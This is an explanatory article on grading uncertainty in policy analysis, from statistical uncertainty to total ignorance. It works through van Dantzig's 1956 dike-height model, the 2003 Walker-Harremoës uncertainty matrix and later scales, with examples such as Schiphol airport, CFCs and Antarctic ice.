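# Levels of uncertainty, from statistical uncertainty to total ignorance

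## Why analysts grade what they do not know

Levels of uncertainty are grades that analysts use to record how far knowledge falls short of what a decision needs. They range from errors that statistics can describe, such as the scatter in repeated measurements, to dangers that nobody has thought of. Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003), in *Defining Uncertainty*, proposed a scale of five levels, from complete knowledge to total ignorance, and several other scales have followed. These scales belong to policy analysis, which estimates for a decision-maker what each available option would lead to. Analysts grade uncertainty because a method that handles measurement error well can give a worthless answer about a process nobody understands.

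A single decision can involve several grades of uncertainty. On 1 February 1953 a storm flood broke the dikes of the south-western Netherlands in 67 places and killed more than 1,800 people. According to TU Delft's teaching text *Economic Optimization Example*, Dutch engineers had until then strengthened dikes mainly from practical experience, with no specified level of safety. The government's Delta Commission enlisted the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam, and David van Dantzig's *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956) set out a method for finding the best dike height. Anyone repeating the exercise today for a dike meant to last until 2100 has to consider storms, greenhouse-gas emissions and ice sheets.

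Analysts have long records of storm tides, with reliable readings at Hook of Holland, near Rotterdam, starting in 1888. The engineer Wemelsfelder plotted how often the high tide passed each height between 1888 and 1937, and on logarithmic paper the points lay close to a straight line. This means that each fixed increase in height divides the yearly chance by the same factor. The mathematicians first estimated that the chance halves with every 21 centimetres, then revised this to 25 after counting only storms that had travelled within a certain band of latitude. An extra metre of dike therefore cuts the chance of a flood to about a twenty-seventh or a sixteenth, depending on which storms are considered relevant. That gap is uncomfortably large, but both figures come from data and an analyst can put error bars on each.

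The average sea level in 2100, which any storm would add to, depends partly on how much greenhouse gas people emit until then. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, grouped the sea-level projections in its 2021 assessment by high, middle and low emissions paths. Analysts can describe each path in detail, but they have no agreed odds on them because which path emissions follow depends on future laws, prices and inventions.

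With ice sheets the trouble lies deeper, in the mechanism. Some of the projections that the IPCC compared include only those ice processes that scientists understand moderately well. Others add marine ice cliff instability, a proposed process in which tall cliffs of ice at the sea's edge collapse under their own weight. Others again rely on structured expert judgement, in which analysts elicit probabilities from experts whose accuracy they have tested on questions with known answers. The projections spread widely, and the IPCC attributes the spread to low agreement both on how to model the ice and on which probability distributions to use. It calls this deep uncertainty, a term for cases in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. (Some writers stretch the term further. The US government's *Frequently Asked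 Questions* on sea-level rise apply it to unpredictable climate policy as well as to abrupt ice-sheet collapse.)

### What a model does for a decision-maker

In policy analysis, a model is a simplified representation of the part of the world that matters to a decision. It describes that part's boundaries, what it contains, and what causes what. Walker and colleagues use the term for sketches of boxes and arrows as well as for computer programs, which are more often called models.

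Van Dantzig's model is small enough to write out. Take a polder, a piece of low-lying land with dikes around it. In any year when the sea rises above the dikes the polder loses everything, to the value *V*; in any other year it loses nothing. Raising the dikes by *X* metres costs a fixed sum plus *k* for each metre. Call the yearly chance of a flood at the present height *p*₀. After the heightening, the chance is *p*₀e^(−*aX*), where *a* expresses how steeply the chance falls with height. If the government sets money aside at an interest rate *r* (written as a fraction) to pay for all future floods, it needs *p*₀*V*e^(−*aX*)/*r*. The best height is the one at which building costs and this reserve add up to the least, and a little calculus gives

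*X* = (1/*a*) ln(*a p*₀ *V* / *r k*).

At that height, the last centimetre of dike costs as much as the losses it averts. Because the polder's value is inside the logarithm, the best dike rises by only one halving step, 21 to 25 centimetres, if the polder turns out to be worth twice what the analyst supposed. An error in *a* matters more, because *a* also appears outside the logarithm.

The steepness *a* in the formula is a parameter, a constant that the analyst holds fixed while the model runs. Inputs include data that describe the system as it stands, such as the present height of the dikes and the value of the goods behind them, and the outside forces that will change it, such as a rising sea. A scenario is a plausible and internally consistent account of how those forces may develop, not a forecast. The heightening *X* is the policy, the one quantity that the government controls.

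A model gives the decision-maker an estimate of the outcomes she cares about under each option, including leaving the dikes alone. Dent, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) point out in *The use of multiple models within an organisation* that doing nothing is also a decision, and that the alternative to an explicit model is usually an unexamined one, which people call gut feeling. They argue that a model is useful because it derives something uncertain (next century's flood losses) from things that people know better (building costs, tide tables). So nobody can judge whether a model has helped without some idea of how uncertain its results remain.

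Van Dantzig devoted a section to "the doubtful constants", for most of which he had only ranges that competent people thought safe. He allowed for dikes sinking relative to the sea by 0.7 metres a century, a figure he called very uncertain. When he gave every constant its least favourable realistic value, the method gave a dike height of 6.73 metres, compared with 4.25 at the time. He thought that combination too gloomy and settled on roughly 6 metres. Researchers still refer to his method seventy years later. Den Heijer, van Gelder and Kok (2025) discuss it in *Risk-Aware Updating of Reliability Standards for Flood Defences*, a study of how to revise the failure probabilities that serve as standards for dikes.

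In artificial intelligence, "model" instead means a program that has learned its behaviour from data. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, regardless of how likely the harm is, such as a storm surge or an AI model's ability to help an intruder break into a computer network. An evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or tends to do, under set conditions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Like the dike-builder, whoever writes a safety case for a frontier model may rely on some things people have measured and others they barely understand.

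### Risk and uncertainty

For most of the twentieth century, economists used only two classes of uncertainty. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, called uncertainty "risk" if people can measure it and kept the word "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. His test was whether one can assemble a group of similar cases. An insurer does not know which house will burn next year, but because it covers thousands of similar houses, it knows roughly how many will and can treat the loss as a regular cost. A manufacturer who wonders whether the public will want a new product has no such group, because his situation is nearly unique, so he forms an opinion and acts on it.

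Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, an article defending his book of almost the same name, used examples to explain what he meant by uncertainty. He counted the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention as uncertain, but not roulette. For such uncertain matters, he wrote, there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". He added that people have to act anyway, and that they mostly behave as though they knew the probabilities and had done the calculation.

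By either man's test, next year's storm is measurable, while emissions in 2100 and the ice are not. Yet neither man kept strictly to two classes. In the same passage, Keynes called life expectancy "only slightly" uncertain and the weather "only moderately" so, which is already a rough scale. Knight allowed that even true uncertainties show some regularity when grouped, and he set apart events so revolutionary and unexpected that one could hardly call the failure to foresee them an error of judgement. Scholars still dispute what he meant by his distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty, but his chapter contains at least the beginnings of a third class.

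### Chance and lack of knowledge

Uncertainty can also be divided by its source, a division that is easy to confuse with Knight's. Dent and colleagues explain it with a coin. If the coin is fair, the chance of heads is one half, and no amount of study will improve anyone's guess about the next toss. This uncertainty belongs to the thing itself and is called variability, or aleatory uncertainty. If the coin may be bent, the chance of heads is itself unknown. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and tossing the coin many times can reduce it.

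Suppose that the second coin lands heads either 30 or 70 per cent of the time, and that both seem equally plausible. The chance of heads is again one half, so a gambler betting on a single toss has no reason to treat the two coins differently. But the gambler can learn from tossing the second coin. If it lands heads, 70 per cent becomes the more plausible figure, and the chance of heads on the next toss rises to 58 per cent, whereas for the fair coin it stays at 50. This is why Dent and colleagues say that the distinction can be moot for a one-off event, though it matters a good deal to anybody deciding whether to pay for research first.

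The storm involves both kinds. Its height varies from year to year no matter how much anyone knows, while the steepness *a* is a fact about the North Sea that more records would let analysts estimate more precisely. But study does not always reduce uncertainty from lack of knowledge. Walker and colleagues observe that new knowledge of a complex process may reveal uncertainties that people had missed or understated, and Antarctica is a fair example. According to the Antarctic Environments Portal, scientists assessed its contribution to sea-level rise as close to zero until the early 2000s. They now argue over how its ice could collapse.

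### Why two classes seemed too few

The division into risk and uncertainty gives an analyst little help with the dike, because it classes both emissions and ice as uncertainty, though they call for different work. She can run her model once for each emissions path and see whether a six-metre dike holds up in all of them, but more runs won't help with the ice if the model describes it wrongly. Estimates classed as risk can also be less reliable than they look. Van Dantzig's pessimistic figure for the chance that the sea would overtop the existing dikes was 0.0038 a year. If every extra 25 centimetres of height halves that chance, the sea passes six metres less than once in 30,000 years. He was extending a line from tide readings that began in 1888, and he conceded that there were no grounds to assume it would hold in the long run. He listed subsiding land, the settling of the dikes themselves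 and the melting of Greenland's ice as reasons the dikes sink relative to the sea. He did not list human emissions or Antarctica, and widening his ranges would not have added them.

In 1995 the Dutch parliament capped Schiphol airport at 44 million passengers a year, which was expected to be enough until at least 2015. According to Walker and Marchau (2003), in *Dealing With Uncertainty in Policy Analysis and Policymaking*, the planners knew they could not predict the economy, so they used three scenarios for its growth and based the cap on the highest. Through 1999 the economy grew at close to the lowest of the three rates, yet passenger numbers exceeded the highest forecast. The planners' model tied passenger numbers to national income. Past data supported that link, but it broke down when the airline KLM made Schiphol a hub for transfers, allied itself with an American carrier and faced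 new competition under European liberalization. The planners had treated an input as uncertain and the form of the model as known. Doubt about that form is called model structure uncertainty, and the word "unmeasurable" is too broad to distinguish it from doubt about next year's growth rate.

By the 1990s environmental policy had made such cases common. Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993), in *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, described a field in which the data were thin, the phenomena new and the computer models essentially untestable, and in which the numbers fed into those models were sometimes guesses collected from experts. They quoted the statistician J. C. Bailar, in whose experience the random variation that statistics handles was small beside everything else that was uncertain about, say, the health risks of a chemical. In place of two classes they distinguished three sorts of uncertainty:

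- Inexactness is the spread of a number, which scientists show with error bars and manage with standard statistical routines.
- Unreliability concerns how much confidence the number deserves, given how people produced it and what they want it for. Judging this takes professional skill of the kind that doctors and engineers have.
- The border with ignorance is where the gaps in the underlying science begin. One cannot describe what lies beyond, but one can record how close to the edge a number stands.

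Funtowicz and Ravetz devised the pedigree, a rating of how a number was produced and how well it is supported. In *Indicators*, they worked through a forecast that the earth would warm by between 1.6 and 4.5 °C by 2030. They expressed the spread as 3 °C, plus or minus about half that, and rated the forecast's reliability for policy as low. For the pedigree, they scored it from 0 to 4 on four counts. It got 2 for theory (computer models without an effective theory behind them), 2 for data (calculated rather than observed), 3 for acceptance by peers and 1 for consensus, because the field was still embryonic. Two forecasts with identical error bars could have very different pedigrees, so a minister who saw only the error bars couldn't tell which forecast was better supported.

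The scheme handles the storm and the ice well. Scatter in the tide readings is inexactness, the long extrapolation from 1888 is a matter of reliability, and uncertainty about the ice sheets lies at the border with ignorance. Emissions in 2100 fit less well. An emissions path describes what people might do. Several paths are possible and nobody can say how likely each one is, which is hardly a problem of poor measurement or a gap in the science. Walker and colleagues drew on the three sorts when they built their own scale, and they gave this situation its own level.

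## The 2003 uncertainty matrix: location, level and nature

Seven researchers from five Dutch and Danish institutions built that scale. Warren Walker had come to Delft from operations research, the mathematical study of how to run services such as fire brigades and airlines. Walker (2011), in *Policy Analysis, 1962-2012*, recalled that when he took up his chair in 2000 he named uncertainty as his field's challenge for the new century, and that one of his first steps afterwards was to define the word. Poul Harremoës, a professor at the Technical University of Denmark, had helped to write a history of environmental surprises, and Martin Krayer von Krauss was his doctoral student. Jan Rotmans and Marjolein van Asselt worked in Maastricht, Jeroen van der Sluijs in Utrecht and Peter Janssen at the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency. Krayer von Krauss (2006), in *Uncertainty in policy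 relevant sciences*, called the scheme the Walker & Harremoës framework, after Walker, its principal author, and Harremoës, who had held the group together.

Analysts used different terms for the same kind of uncertainty and the same term for different kinds, so anyone who had not worked on a study could hardly tell which uncertainties it had covered. Earlier classifications helped only a little. Some sorted uncertainty by its place in a model, some reduced it to error, and some did not separate how much is unknown from why it is unknown. To solve this problem, Walker and colleagues wanted categories that covered every kind of uncertainty they had found in the literature.

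"Defining Uncertainty" (2003) defines uncertainty as "any departure from the unachievable ideal of complete determinism". By this definition, an analyst is uncertain about a throw of dice, a badly surveyed dike and the climate of 2100, and can be uncertain even with plenty of information. The paper describes each uncertainty by its location, level and nature. The location is the part of the analysis where the uncertainty lies. The level is how far knowledge falls short, on a scale from determinism to total ignorance. The nature is whether the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge or from variation in the thing itself.

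The 2003 scheme covers only what the paper calls the modeller's view. A minister who knows exactly how much land a dike would save may still not know how to weigh that land against the cost, and the scheme leaves this doubt to the decision-maker. Deep uncertainty includes disagreement about the value of outcomes, so part of it falls outside the scheme. In his lecture eight years later, Walker listed the weights people give to outcomes among the locations identified in 2003. The paper has no such location, although values enter it through the choice of what to study.

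### Where the uncertainty lies

Harremoës (2003), in *The Need to Account for Uncertainty in Public Decision Making*, which appeared in the same issue of the same journal, wrote a model out in a form that makes most of the locations easy to find. Slightly simplified, it is

effect = *f*(inputs; parameters) + error.

For the dike, the effect is the flood loss that the government should expect, *f* is the formula that van Dantzig used to calculate it, the inputs describe the sea and the polder, and the parameters are constants such as the steepness *a*. Walker and colleagues distinguished five locations:

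- Context is the choice of what the analysis covers and which question it answers. An analyst who counts only lost property and one who also counts lost lives may both calculate correctly and still recommend different dikes.
- Model uncertainty has two parts. Model structure uncertainty is doubt about the form of *f*: several forms may be plausible, or every form on offer may be inadequate. Technical uncertainty comes from faults in software or hardware, such as the flaw in early Pentium processors that made some of their calculations wrong.
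- Inputs divide into driving forces, such as storms and emissions, and system data, such as a survey of the dike's height.
- Some parameters are exact, such as π, and some are so well measured that analysts treat them as exact, such as the strength of gravity at a given place. An analyst chooses others in advance from experience, as with the interest rate *r*, or calibrates them, which means adjusting them until the model's results match past measurements.
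- Outcome uncertainty is the total that has built up from all the other locations by the time the model gives its result.

An analyst can move uncertainty from one location to another without removing any. A simple model with few parameters may describe reality badly, so that the main uncertainty is about its structure. Adding parameters can make the model fit past data closely, but the data may contain too little information to estimate them all, which shifts the main uncertainty to the parameters. Walker and colleagues warned that, for a given set of data, a more complicated model may even give less certain results.

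The location of an uncertainty also depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of her model. Uncertainty about Antarctic ice is in the inputs if she takes a sea-level figure for 2100 from a report, but in the model structure if she models the ice herself. *Uncertainty location*, a guidance page from the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (PBL), says more generally that choices about context partly reappear in the data, models and outcomes the analyst then uses.

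### From determinism to total ignorance

Determinism, at one end of the scale, means knowing everything precisely. Nobody has such knowledge, if only because every measurement is slightly off, so in practice the scale starts with statistical uncertainty, which is any uncertainty that statistics can describe adequately. Even doubt about a model's structure belongs here if the analyst can state in statistical terms how far the model differs from reality.

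Scenario uncertainty means that the analyst can list possible outcomes but understands their mechanisms too poorly to give them probabilities. Walker and colleagues say it begins where a continuum of outcomes with probabilities changes to a range of discrete possibilities without them, from which the analyst has to pick some to study. Those two changes need not happen together, and the level should depend on whether the analyst has grounds for probabilities. A die roll has six discrete outcomes with known odds, so it is surely a case of statistical uncertainty. Van Dantzig had continuous ranges for constants such as the rate at which a dike sinks, but he had no probabilities for most of them, so these ranges look like scenario uncertainty.

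Van der Sluijs, Risbey and colleagues (2003) adapted the scheme for the environmental agency in *RIVM/MNP Guidance for Uncertainty Assessment and Communication*. They put the boundary more simply, describing statistical uncertainty as a range plus a chance and scenario uncertainty as a range of "what-if" options. They held that one cannot even specify a degree of belief at the scenario level. People who would use probability at every level dispute this.

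Scenario uncertainty can concern the assumptions behind a result, which developments matter, or how far those developments will go. Schiphol's planners allowed for uncertainty about how much the economy would grow, but not about whether an airline's choice of hub might also matter.

Recognized ignorance means knowing that we don't understand the mechanisms and that we lack both statistics and a sound basis for scenarios. Analysts also understand the mechanisms poorly under scenario uncertainty, so the boundary between the two levels depends on how weak the basis for scenarios has to be. Van der Sluijs and colleagues used a slightly different test, whether one can establish any useful estimate, but neither test has a threshold. In the ice example, an analyst can run her model with and without collapsing ice cliffs, which makes the collapse look like scenario uncertainty. If she doubts that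 either run resembles what Antarctica would do, she is closer to recognized ignorance.

Walker and colleagues further divided ignorance into reducible ignorance, which research may resolve, and irreducible ignorance, or indeterminacy, which no amount of research can resolve. Harremoës wrote that knowledge might stay out of reach because a system is chaotic or because it has so many relationships and parameters that nobody can identify them all. Although he had co-written the 2003 paper, which aimed to harmonize the vocabulary, he departed from it by making indeterminacy a separate level between recognized and total ignorance. According to the glossary by van der Sluijs and colleagues, van Asselt's typology of 2000 had applied "reducible ignorance" to processes that nobody has yet observed or imagined, which the 2003 scale would class as total ignorance.

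Splitting ignorance into reducible and irreducible also confuses two dimensions of the matrix, because it brings part of the *nature* of an uncertainty into the scale of levels. Analysts consider nature mainly to learn whether research would help.

Total ignorance means that we do not know that we do not know. Its boundary with recognized ignorance is easier to state than the others, because it depends only on whether anyone has noticed the gap. Walker and colleagues drew this end of the scale as an arrow that keeps going, since we cannot know the full extent of our ignorance. (Some critics deny that ignorance belongs on the same line as the other levels at all.)

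Harremoës classed the introduction of CFCs as a case of total ignorance, which he called "absolute" ignorance. CFCs replaced ammonia in refrigerators because ammonia had harmed workers. Nobody at the time suspected that CFCs might damage the ozone layer, and people considered their chemical inertness a virtue. He treated antibiotics in animal feed as scenario uncertainty because anyone could foresee that bacteria might become resistant, but nobody could say how probable this was.

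### What the statistical level takes for granted

Analysts who report only statistical uncertainty assume that the relationships in their model describe reality reasonably well and that the calibration data represent the circumstances in which they will use the model. According to Walker and colleagues, if either assumption fails, deeper uncertainty matters more than statistical uncertainty, and the error bars deserve less attention.

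The assumptions held in New York around 1970, when Walker worked on a study of the city's fire department. The team used alarms from 1967 to 1969 to predict what share of the calls from each street alarm box in the Bronx would be for building fires. The prediction was less than half a per cent for one box and almost 32 per cent for another about three blocks away on the same street. In 1970 the two boxes produced about the same number of alarms, but the first signalled no building fires and the second signalled 25, 12 of them serious. The department could safely send fewer engines to boxes like the first. Walker added that the policy would not have worked well if the pattern of alarms had been changing from year to year.

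The dike-builders had less evidence when they extended Wemelsfelder's line far above the tides in his fifty years of readings. Data series seldom contain extreme events, as Harremoës pointed out, so anyone who extrapolates to such events is relying on theory. Modellers usually check a model by fitting its parameters to one half of a record and testing it on the other half, but this does not help much because both halves come from the same stretch of mostly ordinary years.

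The assumptions can therefore fail without the statistics showing it. Wemelsfelder's line fits his readings equally well whether or not it holds at six metres, and none of those readings comes from the climate of 2100. An analyst can reasonably treat the uncertainty as statistical for next winter's storms, at heights the tide gauges have often recorded. To do the same for a six-metre flood at the end of the century, she needs a reason from outside the tide record to believe that the line still applies.

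### Lack of knowledge or variability

Recording the nature of an uncertainty helps an analyst judge whether research would reduce it. Walker and colleagues named four sources of variability: the randomness of nature, the behaviour of individuals, the dynamics of whole societies, and technological surprise. Technological surprise, a category van Asselt had already used, includes breakthroughs and the unexpected side-effects of a technology.

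Side-effects seem out of place under variability. The chemistry by which CFCs damage ozone did not vary, and research revealed the danger. MTBE, an additive that replaced lead in petrol, is an even clearer case. It leaked into groundwater, where it persisted and gave the water a nasty taste and smell. Harremoës reported that scientific publications had described these properties since the 1960s and textbooks since the 1970s, but that the experts behind the decision to use MTBE specialized in air pollution, engines and oil. If a textbook could have removed their uncertainty, it came from lack of knowledge rather than variability.

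Similarly, the glossary by van der Sluijs and colleagues defines variability as an attribute of reality, whereas surprise depends on what a particular person expected.

Breakthroughs fit under variability better than side-effects do. Which energy technologies exist in 2100 depends partly on decisions people have not yet made, so no study today could determine the answer. It would make more sense to split technological surprise, leaving the course of invention under variability and moving side-effects to lack of knowledge. This matters because an agency that attributes the unknown effects of a new chemical to variability has an excuse not to pay for tests that might reveal them.

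Walker and colleagues conceded that it may be hard to tell which part of such an uncertainty could be reduced by research. Van der Sluijs and colleagues went further and wrote that researchers often choose for themselves where to draw the line between the two natures.

### The matrix filled in for a dike

The matrix has a row for each location, three columns for level and two for nature. Walker and colleagues left it to later work to try it out on real cases. Suppose that an analyst is planning a dike to last until 2100, and that she has extended van Dantzig's model with a link from emissions, through melting ice, to the level of the sea. She might fill in the matrix like this, with a dash where she has nothing worth recording:

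| Location | Statistical uncertainty | Scenario uncertainty | Recognized ignorance | Due to lack of knowledge | Due to variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | — | Whether to count lost lives as well as lost property | What people will want to protect in 2100 | What residents would count as a loss today | How values change over the century |
| Model structure | Scatter of the tide readings around the fitted line | Sea level with and without collapsing ice cliffs | How the ice would behave once a collapse began | The physics of the ice | The seasonal pattern of storms |
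| Technical implementation | Rounding errors | — | Bugs that the team suspects but cannot find | All of it | — |
| Driving forces | The highest storm tide in a given year | Emissions until 2100 | The effect of energy technologies not yet invented | How well existing climate laws work | Storms, politics and invention |
| System data | The surveyed height of the dike | The polder's worth under rival methods of valuation | Weak spots inside old dikes that nobody has examined | Height, worth and weak spots | Goods and livestock that come and go |
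| Parameters | Sampling error in *a* | Which storms to use in estimating *a*; how fast the dike sinks | The value of *a* in a climate nobody has recorded | *a* and the rate of sinking | The interest rate *r* |
| Outcomes | Flood losses over the next few years | Losses in 2100 on each emissions path | Losses after a collapse of the ice | The share due to the ice and to *a* | The share due to storms and emissions |

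One location can hold several levels of uncertainty at once, and so can a single number within it, such as the steepness *a*. The sampling error around any estimate of *a* is statistical uncertainty. The choice of which storms to count is scenario uncertainty. How steeply the chance will fall in a warmer century is recognized ignorance, because nobody has data on it. Van der Sluijs and colleagues suggest numbering each source of uncertainty, so that a reader can follow it from one cell to another, and explaining every grade in a separate table.

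The matrix also describes uncertainty at a single moment. A matrix based on van Dantzig's 1956 list of dangers would not have included Antarctica, which would hardly have counted in the 1990s either. Its ice now takes up three cells in the row for model structure. Research could eventually move it into the statistical column, but could also reveal processes that nobody has thought of modelling.

A deeper level of uncertainty can matter less than a shallower one. If the analyst were designing a temporary barrier to last five winters, her ignorance about the ice would do little harm, because the scatter in storm tides would largely determine the height she needed. For this reason, van der Sluijs and colleagues have analysts mark each entry A, B or C, from crucial to medium importance, and leave out anything that hardly matters. The ice might be an A for the dike of 2100 but would need no entry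 for the temporary barrier. They also added columns for how well the evidence supports a claim and how far the analyst's values influenced her choices.

The scale has five levels, but the matrix has columns for only three, leaving out determinism and total ignorance. Omitting determinism does no harm, since nobody attains it, but omitting total ignorance is more awkward. Walker and colleagues state elsewhere in the paper that uncertainty from variability can fall into any of four levels, including total ignorance, and they describe the matrix as a means to "a complete inventory" of where the uncertainties are. A column for total ignorance would stay empty, because an analyst cannot write down what has never occurred to her. But without one, a reader who sees an entry in every cell may take the list to be complete.

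Their partial remedy is to have peer reviewers apply the matrix again, in case the original team overlooked something. This can work when the reviewers know something the team doesn't. Harremoës distinguished personal ignorance, which education can correct, from communal ignorance, where nobody knows. A groundwater chemist could have added the missing entry for MTBE, but no reviewer could have warned the first makers of CFCs about ozone, because nobody knew of the danger then.

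## Later scales and how their levels correspond

Variants of the 2003 scheme soon multiplied, some meant to repair its faults and others to fit it to a particular field. Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau (2010), in *Classifying and communicating uncertainties in model-based policy analysis*, reviewed the variants and combined them in a new framework. They kept location, level and nature but defined the levels differently. In 2003 an analyst had to judge how well anyone understood the mechanism behind an outcome. Under the 2010 definitions she looks at what she can still do with the possible outcomes. Kwakkel, Mens and colleagues (2011), in *Uncertainty Terminology*, a guide for Dutch researchers working on climate adaptation, give the definitions in an adapted form:

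- Under shallow uncertainty, the analyst can list the possibilities and give them probabilities, whether these come from data or express her own degree of belief.
- Under medium uncertainty, she can list the possibilities and put them in order of likelihood, but cannot say how much likelier one is than another.
- Under deep uncertainty, she can list the possibilities but not rank them.
- Under recognized ignorance, she cannot list them, though she admits that something may surprise her.

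These definitions solve some of the problems with the 2003 boundaries. The level no longer depends on whether the possibilities form a continuum or a short list, so the die and van Dantzig's ranges are no longer awkward cases. The boundary with ignorance is also easier to check, because an analyst can try to list the possibilities and see whether she can.

The 2003 scale also had no level for an analyst who can rank possibilities by likelihood but cannot assign them probabilities, although such a ranking can narrow an estimate considerably. Suppose that flood losses behind a dike would average 10 million euros a year on a low emissions path, 30 million on a middle path and 110 million on a high one. Without a ranking, the expected loss could be anywhere from 10 to 110 million. If the analyst judges the middle path the most likely and the high path the least likely, the high path's probability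 cannot exceed one third, and the expected loss must lie between 20 and 50 million. It is lowest when the middle and low paths are equally likely and the high path has zero probability, and highest when all three are equally likely. The calculation assumes that one of the three paths will occur, so it has no basis under recognized ignorance.

The new definitions have drawbacks. Because a degree of belief counts as a probability, an analyst who is willing to bet on an emissions path has only shallow uncertainty about it, while a colleague with the same information who refuses to bet has deep uncertainty. Kwakkel and colleagues write of being "able or willing" to rank. PBL's *Uncertainty level*, which follows the 2003 definitions, would put both analysts at the scenario level, because nobody understands the mechanisms well enough. The older definitions also showed research funders what was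 missing, which "cannot rank" does not. Recognized ignorance has become vaguer too. In 2003 it could mean knowing of a particular gap, such as how the ice would behave once a collapse began. Kwakkel and colleagues give the example of keeping open the possibility of being wrong, which a careful analyst ought to do in every study.

Kwakkel and colleagues number these levels from 2 to 5 because they add "recognized uncertainty" as level 1. At level 1, an analyst admits that she is uncertain but cannot or will not measure her uncertainty. At most, she changes a parameter by a small fraction and checks how much the result changes. Ranking this as the mildest level is odd, because an analyst who has not measured her uncertainty cannot know that it is small.

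### The numbered scales and the meaning of "deep"

Hugh Courtney had already set out four numbered levels of uncertainty for business strategy in 2001: a clear enough future, alternate futures, a range of futures, and true ambiguity. *Deep Uncertainty*, a 2013 encyclopedia entry by Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, cites him and uses some of the same labels. It puts five levels between complete certainty and total ignorance: a clear enough future, alternate futures with probabilities, alternate futures with a ranking, a multiplicity of futures, and an unknown future. These match the five levels of Kwakkel and colleagues. The entry's example of level 3 is a set of three air traffic forecasts, each based on a different rate of economic growth, which planners then rank by likelihood. Ranking would not have helped Schiphol's planners, because none of their three scenarios allowed for KLM's hub.

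Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel apply the levels to the future world, the model of the system in that world, the outcomes, and the weights that stakeholders give to the outcomes. Including the weights brings in disagreement over values, which the 2003 scheme left to the decision-maker. In their encyclopedia entry, "deep" uncertainty covers levels 4 and 5, while Kwakkel and colleagues use the term only for level 4.

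A group can be at level 4 simply because its members cannot agree on a ranking. Suppose one glaciologist puts the chance of ice cliffs collapsing this century at 20 per cent and another puts it at 70. Each is at level 2, but a minister with no reason to prefer either is at level 4. If the higher figure had been 40 per cent, both would think collapse less likely than not, so the minister would have a ranking and be at level 3.

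The encyclopedia entry splits the usual definition of deep uncertainty, which Lempert had co-written, between two levels. It assigns "cannot agree" to level 4 and "do not know" to level 5. This conflicts with the entry's own account of level 4, which includes people who cannot rank the possibilities because they know too little about the mechanism.

People may also disagree about which level applies. *Levels of Uncertainty* (2021), a blog post that summarizes an earlier four-level version, recommends working at the deepest level anyone proposes until evidence persuades that person otherwise. This rule guards against false confidence, but it lets a single doubter overrule everyone else's probability estimates.

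Marchau, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, use four levels and have none for ranking. They divide level 4 into 4a and 4b and reserve the word "deep" for these. An analyst at each level has the following to work with:

| Level | Future | Model | Outcomes | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One clear enough future | One model without chance in it | A single estimate for each | One set |
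| 2 | Several futures with probabilities | One model with chance in it | A confidence interval for each | Several sets with probabilities |
| 3 | A few plausible futures | A few alternatives | A limited range | A limited range |
| 4a | Many plausible futures | Many alternatives | A wide range | A wide range |
| 4b | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Their everyday examples are rubbish collection (level 1), choosing a supermarket queue (level 2), and leaving an umbrella in the car in case it rains (level 3).

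Levels 3 and 4a differ mainly in the number of possibilities, and Marchau and colleagues do not say at what number a few become many. The count also depends on how the analyst groups the possibilities. For the dike she might have three emissions paths, two accounts of the ice, three ways of valuing the polder and two selections of storms. That makes ten alternatives if she lists them separately and 36 futures if she combines them. According to the book's preface, a situation is also deeply uncertain if the experts do not know the probabilities, which is already true at level 3. The boundary makes more sense as a practical one. Planners can check a plan against each future when there are only a few, and Marchau and colleagues call uncertainty deep once such checks are no longer enough.

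A level number therefore means little without its source. In the encyclopedia entry, Level 4 is a list of possibilities that nobody can rank. In the 2019 book, it covers either many possible futures or an unknown one, and in Walker's 2011 lecture it covers only an unknown future. Both the lecture and the book credit their four levels to the 2003 paper, although that paper's scale had three levels between the extremes.

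Oehmen and Kwakkel (2022), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Ignorance in Engineering Systems Design*, reduce the scale to three levels. People face risk if they know the probability distribution, uncertainty if they do not, and ignorance if they do not know what they do not know. Oehmen and Kwakkel call this "broadly coherent" with the finer scales. That is fair for probabilities, but their definition of ignorance is close to the 2003 paper's total ignorance and leaves no obvious place for recognized ignorance. They avoid the muddle over disagreement by grading conflict over values separately, so two parties can agree on the odds of a flood but disagree about what a flooded village is worth.

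### Grading by the object of doubt

Spiegelhalter and Riesch (2011), in *Don't know, can't know*, grade uncertainty by what a person is uncertain about, however much or little she can say about it. They treat uncertainty as a relation that has an object, a source and an owner. Their five levels are five kinds of object, and van Dantzig's work of 1956 offers an example of each:

- Event uncertainty: whether the sea will pass the top of the dike in a given year.
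- Parameter uncertainty: the value of the steepness *a*.
- Model uncertainty: whether a straight line or a slightly bent one describes the tides better.
- Acknowledged inadequacy: van Dantzig conceded that he had no grounds for assuming the line would hold in the long run.
- Unknown inadequacy: human emissions and Antarctica, neither of which was on his list of dangers.

Spiegelhalter's slides for a talk at the LSE (2010) list a source for each level of uncertainty. The first three are the unavoidable unpredictability of events, limited information about parameters, and limited knowledge about the structure of the model. The other two are acknowledged inadequacies, which he links to indeterminacy, and unknown inadequacies, which he links to ignorance.

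A modeller can calculate with uncertainty about events, parameters and models within the analysis, but inadequacies lie outside it. Spiegelhalter and Riesch express how far they trust the modelling as a whole by judging the quality of the evidence, drawing on GRADE, a scale that medical reviewers use to rate the evidence for treatments. Their approach resembles the pedigree of Funtowicz and Ravetz.

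*Decision-making under model misspecification*, a paper on climate policy, makes a similar division in mathematical terms. The decision-maker has a set of models *q*θ, one for each value of a parameter θ, and each model is a probability distribution over possible outcomes. Uncertainty within a model is risk, uncertainty about which model is right is ambiguity, and doubt about whether any of them is adequate is misspecification. In van Dantzig's case θ is the steepness *a*. He faced risk because, even if he had known *a*, he could not have known in which year the flood would come. He faced ambiguity because he did not know *a*, and misspecification because the chance might not fall exponentially.

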